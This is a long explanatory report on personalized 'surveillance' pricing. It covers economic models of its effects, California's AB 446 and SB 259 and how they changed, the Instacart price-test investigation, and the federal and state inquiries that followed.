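In a simple model, two stores sit at opposite ends of a mile-long road, with customers spread evenly along it. Both sell a thermometer that costs them $10, and every customer finds a mile of travel as bad as paying $10. If each store has to set one price, both charge $20. Suppose instead that both stores can see where each customer lives and set prices accordingly. For someone a quarter of a mile from the first store, the trip there is equivalent to paying $2.50 and the trip to the other store to paying $7.50, so the nearer store can charge at most $5 more than its rival. The rival will go as low as $10 to win the sale, so this customer pays $15. A customer in the middle pays $10, and only those living right beside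 a store still pay $20. In this example, nobody pays more under personal prices, and the stores make less money.

This example adds dollar amounts to a 1988 model by Thisse and Vives. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) shows how far the model's conclusion extends. Even on the same road, the conclusion depends on where customers live. If most of them live near the middle, the stores compete harder for them and the uniform price falls below $20. Personal prices don't change, because each depends on only one customer's location, so people at the ends of the road now pay more than they would under a uniform price.

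In Rhodes and Zhou's general model, which allows any number of sellers, the effect of personal prices depends mainly on how many potential buyers actually buy. If everyone would buy from some seller even at uniform prices, personal prices reduce profits and raise consumer surplus overall, given a common assumption about how tastes vary. Customers who strongly prefer one seller still pay more. If high costs keep many people out of the market, the opposite can happen, because some customers value only one product at more than it costs to make, and its seller can charge them the most they would pay. Over the longer run, personal prices benefit consumers in the model if new firms can enter freely.

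All of this assumes that every seller has the data. When only some do, Rhodes and Zhou found that consumers can be worse off than if all sellers personalized prices or none did. This is a concern in retail, where a large chain with a loyalty program has far more data than the shop across the street. The privacy committee similarly said that a firm with better data can use targeted offers to keep its customers loyal, which makes them harder for rivals to win. Rhodes and Zhou suggest either making the firm share its data with competitors or stopping it from personalizing prices. Sharing might lower prices, but it would also spread people's personal information further.

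Equal data among sellers does not guarantee that consumers gain, either. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) presents a model of two sellers in which consumer welfare falls as their algorithms become more alike, because the sellers more often set the same price. This could matter if many retailers buy their pricing tools from the same few companies.

### The argument over eggs

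In July 2026, economists Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer applied the simplest theory to groceries in *The Perils of Personalized Pricing*, published in The Sling. In their example, a grocer breaks even on a dozen eggs at $2.50 and charges everyone $3.00. A shopper willing to pay $3.50 comes out 50 cents ahead, until the grocer learns what she would pay and charges her $3.50. A shopper willing to pay only $2.65 can now buy eggs at that price, but gains nothing because it is the most she would pay.

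Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, replied in CCIA's *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026) that stores have competitors and can't know exactly what each customer would pay. A store that guesses slightly too low loses a few cents, while one that guesses slightly too high loses the sale, so a cautious store will price below its best guess. This is a good objection to Sicard and Singer's example, and the ZipRecruiter results support it. Wagener also cited that experiment, but he mentioned only that 60% or more of customers would have paid less and left out the fall in consumer surplus.

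Wagener then argued that Rhodes and Zhou's result for markets where nearly everyone buys should apply to groceries. But Rhodes and Zhou assume that sellers know every customer's preferences perfectly, an assumption Wagener had just called implausible. Their favorable result also requires competing stores to have equally good data. And although nearly everyone buys groceries, far fewer people buy any particular item.

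Wagener also cited food retailers' average net profit of only about 2%. This suggests that grocers are not charging shoppers the most they would pay. It also gives grocers a strong reason to try to charge a little more, because a store with a 2% margin that collects 1% more revenue at no extra cost increases its profit by half.

### Would firms pay for tools that lowered prices?

Companies can profit from pricing tools that lower prices, although one argument for the California ban was that they would not pay for such tools. In the 50-buyer example, the seller made an extra $6 by cutting the price for 22 people and raising it for nobody. In the Prague simulation, personal prices raised the platform's profit while average fares fell slightly. Competition can also push firms into buying tools that lower all their profits. If one store on the mile-long road starts offering personal prices, the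 other has to follow or lose customers, and both earn less than they did at $20.

The argument is right that some of a seller's gain often comes from charging certain people more. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) shows in unusual detail how this works for ordinary goods. The three researchers designed a coupon system for a large US online home-decor retailer, which emails its customers a daily discount of between 10% and 20%. The system used 61 measures of the date and each customer's behavior, including site visits, items in the shopping cart and past coupon use, to estimate how much a bigger discount would raise the chance of a purchase.

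In mid-2024 the retailer tried the system on a random half of 20 million customers. The other half stayed with the existing method, which sorted people into rough clusters, and both methods had the same discount budget. Over 11 days, the new system produced 4.5% more revenue and 5.6% more profit. It sent out only about 12% more coupons for 12% off than the old method did, but revenue from orders that used them tripled, which suggests that it was giving them to people who were going to buy anyway. Revenue from the 20% coupons rose by a fifth, although the system sent only 3% more of them, presumably because they were reaching people who needed persuading.

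A customer who gets 12% off instead of 15% pays about 3.5% more. So some of the retailer's customers paid more because of their individual profiles, and others paid less. Baek and colleagues did not measure consumer surplus, so it is unclear whether customers gained or lost overall. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) may make such questions easier to answer. It sets out a way to calculate, from observed market data, the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus that price discrimination could have caused.

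The argument holds up better in a weaker form, which is that a firm's willingness to pay for data does not prove that the data benefits society. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026) fitted a model of the whole economy to data on US firms and estimated that advances in data processing had raised productivity by 3.8% to 4.4% over two decades but welfare by only 0.3% to 1.4%. Part of the gap arises because firms produce too much information. Some of what a firm earns from knowing its customers is money the customers would otherwise have kept, so the firm has a reason to keep gathering data after the wider benefit has run out.

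### Is charging one person more a losing strategy?

Chamber of Progress called using personal data to charge a customer more "a losing strategy", because a competitor would win the sale. This is right for the customer in the middle of the road, but a store can charge the customer who lives beside it up to $10 more than its rival does without losing the sale.

Wagener's more careful version is that a store can't take more from a customer than it would cost that customer to switch, which is very little for eggs that people buy every week. But switching costs vary by person and occasion. They are high for the father looking for a thermometer at midnight, and personal data is useful to a seller because it helps find people like him. Some critics of surveillance pricing also accept that competition limits it. An article in The Sling argues that the practice would be unstable without market concentration.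 The two sides disagree mostly about how much competition shoppers can count on.

The home-decor retailer is the best evidence that competition limits how much more a seller can charge someone but does not make every increase unprofitable. Its customers could easily compare prices online, and it still made money by giving smaller discounts to people who were likely to buy anyway. Consumer Reports had warned that companies can tell when a loyal customer will keep coming back without a discount. Loyalty did not always cost people money here, though, since customers who opened the most emails tended to get the best coupons. The test lasted only 11 days, so it can't show whether the customers with smaller discounts would eventually have gone elsewhere.

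### Fairness, privacy and urgent need

Consumer surplus leaves out much of what people object to in surveillance pricing, so a person could accept all of these results and still want a ban. A person could also oppose a ban even if the practice lowered consumer surplus.

One objection to personal prices is that someone else paid less. Dubé and Misra point out that in a market like ZipRecruiter's, only a uniform price passes the "no envy" test, under which nobody would rather have someone else's deal. Companies take this reaction seriously. ZipRecruiter's managers capped personal prices at $499 partly because they worried about losing customers' goodwill. Economists who interviewed 200 US price setters in the 1990s heard that they avoided departing from cost-based prices because of how customers would see it, according to *Your Data, Their Profit*, testimony to Congress from the progressive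 policy group Groundwork Collaborative.

But equal prices can leave people out, as the $4 buyer shows. In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) separate envy over prices from other concerns, such as how heavily a price burdens a buyer and who gets the good at all. For a vaccine, access may matter far more than envy, and they found that personalized subsidies could get it to more people while making better use of the budget. Rules that allow personalized prices but restrict what they can depend on have losers too. In the model from *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025), a non-discrimination rule helps buyers who place a middling value on the good, but the seller still charges those who value it most all they would pay and shuts out those who value it least.

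The privacy objection applies even to people who pay less. Sicard and Singer argue that control over one's information is valuable in itself, that surveillance pricing destroys this value without compensation, and that sellers will keep looking for more data because it makes their prices more effective. A shopper whose data earns a $2 coupon may still wish the store had never collected it. On this view, an estimate of consumer surplus that counts only money leaves out a loss. A pricing ban would address that loss only indirectly, by removing one reason to collect the data. Stores could still use it for advertising.

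Willingness to pay doesn't always reflect what someone can afford, the Consumer Federation of America notes, because necessity also raises it. The privacy committee gave an example much like the late-night father, a new parent looking for diapers in an unfamiliar 24-hour store. Such cases weaken the common defense that surveillance pricing charges the rich more to give the poor discounts. At ZipRecruiter, the customers who lost were mostly bigger firms, and Dubé and Misra found that personal prices could be the better choice if a policymaker gave enough extra weight to the customers who started with the least surplus. But a parent who has run out of diapers may be poor and have no other store within reach. When a shortage raises the price for everyone, the higher price can encourage suppliers to send more, but charging one desperate parent extra for diapers already on the shelf doesn't have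 that benefit.

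## California's first bills, 2025

Within three weeks of the FTC staff's first findings, California legislators introduced two bills against surveillance pricing. Senator Aisha Wahab introduced SB 259 on 3 February 2025, and Ward introduced AB 446 on 6 February. Both bills were meant to fill the same gap in state law, but they defined the ban differently.

### The gap in the privacy act

The CCPA lets Californians see, correct and delete their personal information, stop its sale, and restrict the use of sensitive information such as their precise location.

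None of this stops a store from setting its own prices with data it lawfully holds. If the late-night father opts out of the sale of his data, the store can't sell his searches to a broker, but it can still use them to charge him $30 for the thermometer. If he suspected this, he could ask the store to delete them, but he would have to ask every other store he uses too. Smaller sellers may not have to comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025) notes that the act covers only businesses that earn more than $25 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers, households or devices, or get at least half their revenue from selling personal information.

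One part of the act, Civil Code section 1798.125, does deal with prices. It bars a business from punishing people who use their privacy rights, for example by charging them more. But the text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) allows a price difference that reasonably reflects what the customer's data is worth to the business. Subdivision (b) lets businesses offer lower prices in return for data, as loyalty programs do, if the customer first agrees. A store that earns about $5 a year from each member's data could therefore give members $5 off and refuse the discount to anyone who opts out.

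The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 446 (Ward)* (2025) warned that subdivision (b) "may inadvertently authorize surveillance pricing" if the business discloses it. That reading seems strained, because the subdivision concerns the value of a shopper's data to the store, while surveillance pricing depends on how much the shopper is willing to pay for the goods. The act's gap on surveillance pricing exists mostly because its other provisions don't restrict pricing.

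Other California laws don't clearly ban surveillance pricing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025), the Unfair Practices Act bans secret rebates and some local price differences, but only when a seller uses them to thwart competition. The broader Unfair Competition Law bans "unfair" business practices, but committee staff knew of no court that had considered whether those include surveillance pricing. A seller that priced by race or another protected trait could violate the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's civil rights law for businesses.

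### AB 446 in the Assembly

The first version of Ward's bill would have banned setting a consumer's price based even partly on personal information gathered through "electronic surveillance technology". It covered services as well as goods, so it would have applied to hotels, rides and tutoring. It had no exemptions, and it counted even anonymous data as personal information.

Opponents raised several objections to AB 446 that were fair readings of its text. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 446 (Ward)* (2025), the American Advertising Federation objected that the bill would stop websites from using someone's browsing to offer them a 15% discount, and grocery loyalty programs from tailoring coupons. Other opponents pointed out that the bill listed a person's residence among the forbidden data, which might stop a business from charging more to serve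 a remote house.

In March, Ward agreed to exempt insurers, price differences based on cost, and discounts open to everyone on equal terms. The amended bill compared each price with a "standard price", meaning a price set for all consumers without using their data. But a store that personalizes every price has no standard price to compare with. By May, Ward had replaced the term with "customized price", which the bill did not define.

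The May version had four main exemptions, which the Assembly Committee on Judiciary illustrated with examples.

| Exemption | Example of what a business could still do |
|---|---|
| Differences based only on cost | Charge $75 to deliver a couch to the Sierra foothills and $25 in central Sacramento |
| Discounts with publicly disclosed criteria | Give 10% off to anyone who joins a mailing list |
| Discounts for broadly defined groups | Take $3 off a movie ticket for people 65 and older |
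| Loyalty programs that shoppers choose to join | Give members one free item for every 10 they buy |

The bill separately exempted insurers and credit decisions based on credit reports. A business that offered one of the exempt discounts had to publish the terms before collecting any data and give the discount to everyone who met them. It could use the data only to run the discount. A loyalty program could meet these rules, but most personalized coupons probably could not. The home-decor retailer, for example, would have had to publish the rule its system used to decide who got which coupon.

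The bill set a penalty of up to $12,500 per violation and counted each affected consumer or transaction as a separate violation. Charging personalized prices to 1,000 people could mean penalties of up to $12.5 million. For intentional violations, the maximum tripled and the business also had to give up all the revenue earned from them. The bill included a private right of action, so consumers could sue for these penalties. The committee suggested letting public prosecutors sue as well.

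AB 446 passed the privacy committee 10 to 3 and the Judiciary Committee 8 to 3. On 12 May the full Assembly passed it 47 to 20, with six more votes than it needed.

### The case against AB 446

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. The coalition said that it opposed pricing based on race, religion, sexuality or political beliefs, but that the bill would also penalize ordinary discounts. In its view, the May version treated any price difference as illegal unless the company could prove that an exemption applied and that it had met all of the exemption's conditions. The coalition predicted that many businesses would cancel even lawful discounts to avoid the cost of defending them in court.

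That risk was real while any customer could sue for up to $12,500 under a bill whose main terms were vague. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary also thought Ward should clarify what "publicly disclosed" meant.

The coalition's other main complaint was about aggregate data, such as a store's total sales with customers' names removed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 446 (Ward)* (2025) quotes an example in which a supermarket checks how much pumpkin pie mix it sold last October before deciding whether to hold a sale. The coalition claimed the store would need consent from every customer who had shopped there. But a sale open to everyone is not a customized price, so the bill would not have banned it.

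The coalition's better example was fresh produce. A supermarket chain may charge different prices for the same fruit in different towns, partly because of what each store's customers bought the year before. Shoppers at one store could count as a "group of consumers", and the May version covered aggregate data, so a court might have treated the local price as surveillance pricing.

Opponents also argued that the bill contradicted the CCPA, an argument they repeated in 2026. They disputed some of the evidence for the bill as well. The Chamber said SFGate's hotel prices differed because California requires booking sites to include all fees in the first price they show. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that this could explain part of the gap, but not a difference of $511 a night. Booking, one of the travel companies, told SFGate that hotels set their own rates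 and could offer what it called discounts by country or to mobile users.

Ward made several concessions at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 15 July. He took aggregate data out of the bill and let only public prosecutors seek civil penalties. Consumers could still sue for a court order to stop the practice, and they could recover their legal fees. A new exemption allowed discounts for shoppers who knowingly gave specific information to get them, as long as the business did not add data from other sources. Ward also agreed to changes for insurers, lenders, paid membership programs and discounts for local residents. The committee passed the bill 10 to 2, but the business groups still opposed it.

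### From all sellers to grocery stores

The concession on lawsuits may have sent the bill to the committee that cut it down. Until July, legislative staff classified AB 446 as having no fiscal effect. But once enforcement depended on public prosecutors, the state Department of Justice said it would need five more staff, at a cost of about $1 million or less. The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the chamber's fiscal committee.

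On 29 August that committee passed AB 446 by 4 votes to 2, with amendments that limited it to grocery establishments and to a "customized price increase". The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 446 (Ward)* (2025) gives no reason for either change. The changes do not seem to have been made to save money, since the committee estimated the Justice Department's costs at $1 million or less both before the amendments, when the ban covered every seller, and after them.

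The word "increase" may have weakened the bill as much as limiting it to groceries did. A grocer could have raised the shelf price for everyone and given coupons only to some shoppers, as in the thermometer example, without giving anyone a customized increase. The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 446* (2025) also dropped two privacy rules. Without them, grocers could have combined the information a shopper gave for a discount with data from elsewhere and reused it for profiling or advertising.

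On 4 September, Ward gave up on the bill for the year. In his statement that day, *Assemblymember Ward's "Surveillance Pricing" Bill (AB 446)*, he blamed "misinformation from the opposition" and the Appropriations Committee's amendments, and said he would not accept "watered-down half measures". Consumer Watchdog, one of the bill's sponsors, said Senate leaders appeared to have accepted a misunderstanding of it.

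Ward did not say which claims he considered false. The Chamber had made stopping the bill a priority and argued that it would disrupt loyalty programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sponsor Pulls California Data-Based Pricing Bill* (2025). By then the bill had exempted loyalty programs for months, provided that every member who met the published terms got the same offer. A warning that the bill would end loyalty programs would have been false. But many programs send different coupons to different members, and until the August amendments the bill would have restricted this practice.

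On 10 September the Senate moved AB 446 to its inactive file, a list of bills that are not moving forward. Ward could have revived it in 2026, the second year of the session, but he introduced AB 2564 instead.

### SB 259 and data from the shopper's device

Wahab's bill, the Fair Online Pricing Act, applied to prices offered through a consumer's phone, computer or other online device. The bill barred sellers from basing these prices on the device's hardware and its condition (including its age and battery level), which software was or wasn't installed, or the device's location. It allowed some uses of location, such as calculating the length of a trip or a surcharge when demand was high nearby.

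An early version also required a link beside each personalized price so shoppers could see the data behind it. Opponents called this impractical, and in April Wahab agreed to replace the link with the words "Price generated with an algorithmic pricing system". By late June the bill had no disclosure rule.

SB 259 set no penalties of its own. Public prosecutors could seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, while consumers who had lost money could sue to get it back or to stop the practice. The Senate passed the bill 30 to 9 on 28 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee then approved it 10 to 4, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 8 to 3.

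The July version of SB 259 let sellers use information that shoppers chose to give them, but restricted what sellers could take from shoppers' devices. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025) used the travel site Expedia as an example. Expedia could offer a discount to anyone who entered Sacramento's airport as their departure point, but could not base the same discount on a phone's GPS or IP address showing that the person was in Sacramento.

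Chamber of Progress objected that retailers can also use device data to lower prices. For example, they might offer discounts to people with older or cheaper phones, who tend to be more sensitive to price. This is plausible, and a flat ban would stop such discounts along with any increases. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted lawmakers to ban specific predatory practices instead of banning whole categories of data and then adding exceptions. It also asked for a narrow definition of "geolocation data", since the bill did not say whether a shopper's city would count.

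The coalition had complained that companies would have to "overhaul their pricing models". The Senate Judiciary Committee took this as apparent confirmation that businesses already used device data and location to set prices. The complaint is weak evidence of that, because the bill then lacked a general exception for stores with different local prices. Even a chain that used a phone's location only to show the nearest store's prices might have had to change its system.

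Wahab narrowed the rule on location again on 5 September. As amended, the California Legislature's *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025) would have let sellers use location in pricing unless they were setting a price "based on inference about the consumer". A week later the Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file.

In August 2026 legislators revived SB 259 with new contents, as a bill about vote-by-mail ballots. LegiScan's *CA SB259* shows that the governor signed it into law on 19 September 2026.

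### Two ways to define the ban

AB 446 defined surveillance pricing by how a seller gathered its data. Any personal information could count if the seller collected it electronically, whether through a website, an app or a camera in a shop. SB 259 instead listed the data that sellers could not use. The table applies the July 2025 version of each bill to four practices.

| Practice | AB 446 | SB 259 |
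|---|---|---|
| Charging someone more because of their past searches | Banned | Allowed |
| Charging Mac users more for the same hotel room | Banned | Banned |
| Advertising 10% off for everyone with a certain brand of phone | Allowed | Banned |
| Showing Mac users more expensive hotels first | Allowed | Allowed |

SB 259 would not have covered the case of the late-night father, because a store can raise his price based on his searches without knowing anything about his phone. The bill would have banned the advertised phone discount, which AB 446 would have allowed as long as the store published the terms and gave the discount to everyone who qualified. Neither bill would have stopped what Orbitz did in 2012, because both regulated prices and not the order in which a site lists its products.

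A short list of banned data is easier to follow and enforce. A company can remove battery level from its pricing software, and an investigator with access to the software can check that it did. But the company can then switch to data that isn't on the list, and a shopper's purchase history may predict what they will pay better than their battery level does. AB 446 ruled out that switch, but it covered so many ordinary discounts that it needed a long set of exemptions, and much of the fight over the bill was about those exemptions.

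The bills' exact wording mattered for Target's app. AB 446's July version would probably have banned the app from switching to a higher price when a phone entered the store. Under SB 259's September version, the switch's legality would have depended on whether Target was charging more because it inferred something about customers, such as that people who had already driven to the store were likely to buy. Target said the app was just showing the store's own price list, which would not have involved any such inference. A prosecutor would have needed Target's internal records to prove a violation.

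## The Instacart price tests and the inquiries that followed

On 9 December 2025, three months after Ward gave up on AB 446, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union reported that Instacart was showing shoppers different prices for the same groceries at the same time. The report gave supporters of a ban a much better-documented case than they had before.

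### Comparing carts

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes five tests from September 2025. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart together, picked the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. For the Safeway stores, they chose in-store pickup so that delivery could not affect the prices. In the fifth, people did the same thing side by side in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. The results looked no different from those of the video calls, even though everyone was in the same place.

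437 people reported prices for stores in Seattle, Saint Paul, Washington, D.C., and North Canton, Ohio. The researchers analyzed 193 of the submissions and discarded the rest as incomplete or incorrect.

The researchers found more than one price for 74% of the Instacart items they checked. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. The largest gap was 23%, for goods such as corn flakes and peanut butter. The same eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, a gap of 20%.

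This is much stronger evidence than two phones showing different Uber fares. At the Saint Paul Target, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If prices had simply changed during the call, the shoppers would be unlikely to fall into such neat groups. In November, 88 more volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

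### The $1,200 estimate

The most quoted number from the investigation was $1,200, the amount the price differences could supposedly cost a household of four in a year. Instacart estimates on its website that such a household spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year. The researchers found that the total for a full cart varied by about 7% on average, and 7% of $17,424 is about $1,220.

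The 7% seems to be the gap between the highest and lowest totals at each store. The totals in the report give these gaps:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
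| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The $1,200 is roughly the difference in spending between a family that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest, if both buy all their groceries on Instacart and everything they buy varies in price as much as the test carts did. Groundwork Collaborative fairly calls this a "cost swing" at one point, but it also says that Instacart's tactics could cost a household about $1,200. The tests can't show that, because a family that landed in a different group each time would pay something in between, and nobody knows what Instacart would have charged everyone without the tests.

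### How a randomized price test works

The software used in the tests came from Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022 for $59 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). The software let retailers test higher and lower prices on shoppers and measure how they responded.

Suppose a store pays $3 for a carton of eggs and wants to know whether to charge $3.99 or $4.79. It could try one price in November and the other in December, but people bake more in December, so it couldn't tell the effect of the price from the effect of the season. Instead it shows each price to 1,000 shoppers chosen by chance. Because the two groups differ only by luck, the store can put any large difference in sales down to the price. If 300 people buy at $3.99 and 270 at $4.79, the store makes $297 from the first group and about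 $483 from the second, and it has a good reason to raise the price for everyone. If only 150 buy at $4.79, it makes about $269 and should stay at $3.99. (These figures are invented.)

A grocer sells thousands of products, so Eversight's software changed the prices of many at once. Instacart said on its website that small changes across a network of stores create "an orthogonal array of data points". In an orthogonal design, the prices of eggs and milk don't rise and fall together, so an analyst can separate the effect of each.

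Instacart said the tests were meant to find places to cut prices. FOX 26 Houston's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash* quotes the company's example, in which a lower price might sell a lot more cereal but not many more frozen vegetables, so the retailer would know to cut the price of cereal. The same result suggests that the retailer could charge more for frozen vegetables without losing many sales. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and its "incremental margins", the extra profit on each additional sale, by 2% to 5%.

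Chance alone decides who sees the higher price, which is what separates such a test from surveillance pricing.

### Did Instacart use personal data?

The investigation showed that shoppers saw different prices, but not that personal data caused the differences. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart, then ran regressions that included several of these factors together. The differences between groups were small and not statistically significant.

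Instacart's explanation fits this result. The company told the researchers that it put customers into test groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said only 10 retail partners ran the tests and most customers saw the standard price.

The researchers' checks could still have missed a link between shoppers' personal data and the prices they saw. With 193 people spread over five stores, the researchers would probably not have detected a modest pattern, and they had not asked the Safeway shoppers about their past use of Instacart. They also had no access to Instacart's data on each person. The price groups don't show whether Instacart used such data, since a company could assign shoppers to groups at random or by profile.

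Two of the investigators, Gardner and Gedye (2026), contrasted Instacart's denial with its patents in *Same Cart, Different Price*, a set of slides for a United Nations working group. The patents mention purchase history, age, gender and income, and describe dividing customers into "subpopulations". Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. Such language is normal in patents, which are evidence of what a company might do but not of how it has set prices.

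The slides also include a figure as a rebuttal to Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price. According to that figure, 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. It comes from the Seattle store alone, and nobody in the tests paid anything. It also doesn't contradict Instacart's claim, because the standard price doesn't have to be the lowest. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the standard price, most shoppers saw it and the rest were offered a discount.

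Instacart said retailers controlled the prices, but Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate prices on the platform. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

Random variation is the better-supported explanation for the item prices, though the only direct evidence for it is Instacart's own statement. Promotions, however, are surveillance pricing when sellers use a customer's behavior or location to choose discounts. Instacart told the researchers that food brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts, and according to its documentation, sellers can target offers by how close a customer is to a competing store.

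The volunteers also saw different "original" prices for the same discounted item. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. The researchers could not say why. At least some of those shoppers were misled about how much they were saving.

### Instacart ends the tests

On 22 December, less than two weeks after the findings came out, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. It said that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would now see the same prices. It also repeated that the tests had not used personal data or individual shopping behavior. Retailers could still charge different prices at different stores.

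Instacart ended the tests it described as random but kept its promotions, and it told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could continue testing them. It had acknowledged that sellers may use data about shoppers' behavior in those promotions.

### The response in Washington

Politicians used different names for the practice. The Monopoly Busters Caucus, a group of House Democrats, called it surveillance pricing and "personalized price gouging". In a letter, the House Oversight Democrats called it dynamic pricing, which is a different practice. The description from Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was closer to the evidence. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests*, he objected to companies using AI to quietly charge people different prices for the same items, an objection that applies whether or not the companies use personal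 data.

On the day the findings came out, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, announced the One Fair Price Act. It would stop companies from using consumers' personal data to set individualized prices, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Cory Booker soon co-sponsored the bill, which went to the Senate commerce committee. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written formal letters to Instacart or the FTC.

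Republicans took an interest too. In March 2026 James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), gave Instacart two weeks to hand over documents about its pricing software, data sources and experiments. He supported using AI to match prices to demand, but worried that a tool shared by many grocers could help them coordinate prices. In his letter, he treated the 23% gap as a sign of surveillance pricing and cited a claim that Orbitz had charged Mac users more, which is not what the *Wall Street Journal* found.

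Reuters reported on 17 December that the FTC was investigating Instacart and had demanded information about Eversight, according to Godoy's *Instacart to Pay $60M to Settle FTC Claims It Deceived Shoppers*. The $60 million settlement came a day later but concerned different conduct. The FTC had accused Instacart of charging for deliveries it advertised as free and of enrolling people in a paid membership without their informed consent. *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Instacart's annual report, states that the order became final on 13 January 2026 and included no admission of liability. The note does not mention a separate inquiry into Eversight, and no outcome of that inquiry has come to light.

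Instacart was also one of nine companies, along with Target, Walmart, Uber and DoorDash, that the FTC ordered in October 2026 to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a study under Section 6(b) and don't mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The companies have 45 days from receipt to answer, so the first replies are due around 12 December. The study may reveal more than the one the FTC began in 2024, because the FTC is now questioning the sellers themselves rather than the firms that supply their tools. Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, said consumers deserve to know whether companies use personal data to estimate the most they would pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). As with the earlier study, the FTC can't publish findings about named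 companies, so shoppers may never find out what it learned about Instacart.

### Bonta's letters to California businesses

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigative sweep on 27 January 2026, without waiting for a new law. In a sweep, his office writes to many companies in an industry to check whether they are complying with a law. Bonta sent these letters to retailers, grocers and hotels with a significant online presence, but did not name them. The California Department of Justice's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) cites the Instacart findings as part of the background.

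He asked how the companies used personal information to set prices and what they told the public about it. He also asked about any pricing experiments and the steps the companies were taking to comply with competition, civil rights and algorithmic pricing laws.

The legal basis was the CCPA's "purpose limitation principle", which lets a business use personal information only in ways consumers would reasonably expect. Bonta argued that shoppers might not expect a store to use their browsing history to set their prices, and that a store that does so may be breaking the law. If he is right, existing law already covers some of the conduct that Ward and Wahab tried to address in 2025.

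But the principle is weaker than a ban. A company can argue about what shoppers expect, and can try to change their expectations by disclosing what it does. Fisher Phillips' *California Takes Aim at Surveillance Pricing* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says a company needs the customer's consent when a new use of data doesn't fit the context in which the company collected it. So a store that got consent could still personalize its prices. The principle also has little bearing on a truly random test, which doesn't use personal information to choose the price.

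These sweeps are slow. Bonta's office announced one covering streaming services in January 2024 and reached its first settlement, for $530,000 with Sling TV, in October 2025. At that pace, the first pricing case would come in the autumn of 2027.

### Should a ban cover prices set by chance?

AB 446 would have banned prices based on personal information, and Consumer Reports' description of Gallego's bill suggests that it would do the same. If Instacart told the truth about its tests, neither bill would have stopped it from showing five prices for a carton of eggs. Lawmakers who wanted to cite the case therefore had to choose between leaving the best-documented example of unequal grocery prices legal and extending a ban on surveillance pricing to tests that might involve no surveillance.

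The best reason to extend the ban to random price tests is that this would make it easier to enforce. If random tests are legal, a company accused of targeting can say it was running one, and a prosecutor needs the company's data to prove otherwise. Random tests can also supply the data a seller needs to personalize prices later.

On the other hand, when prices are assigned at random, shoppers who are desperate or in a hurry, like the father who needs a thermometer at midnight, are no more likely than anyone else to see the higher price. Most of the harm in the economic models comes from sellers identifying the buyers who will pay more, which they can't do by assigning prices at random. Retailers learn something useful from these tests and sometimes lower a price as a result. They could learn much of it by changing prices at some stores and not others, which Instacart still allows, but the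 results would be less precise because different stores have different customers.

A ban on random prices would also have to cover coupons. Otherwise, a grocer could list eggs at $4.79 for everyone and give discounts to randomly chosen customers.

Ward chose the broader approach in 2026. The March version of AB 2564 counted random variation in online prices as surveillance pricing, so a prosecutor would not have had to prove that Instacart used anyone's data.

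## AB 2564 from February to July 2026

Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced AB 2564 on 20 February 2026. Its sponsors, the groups that help write and promote a bill, were Consumer Reports, TechEquity Action and Consumer Watchdog. His office announced the bill with the slogan "One product, one price", an overstatement because the bill still allowed many kinds of discount. Wahab, who had written SB 259, signed on as principal coauthor.

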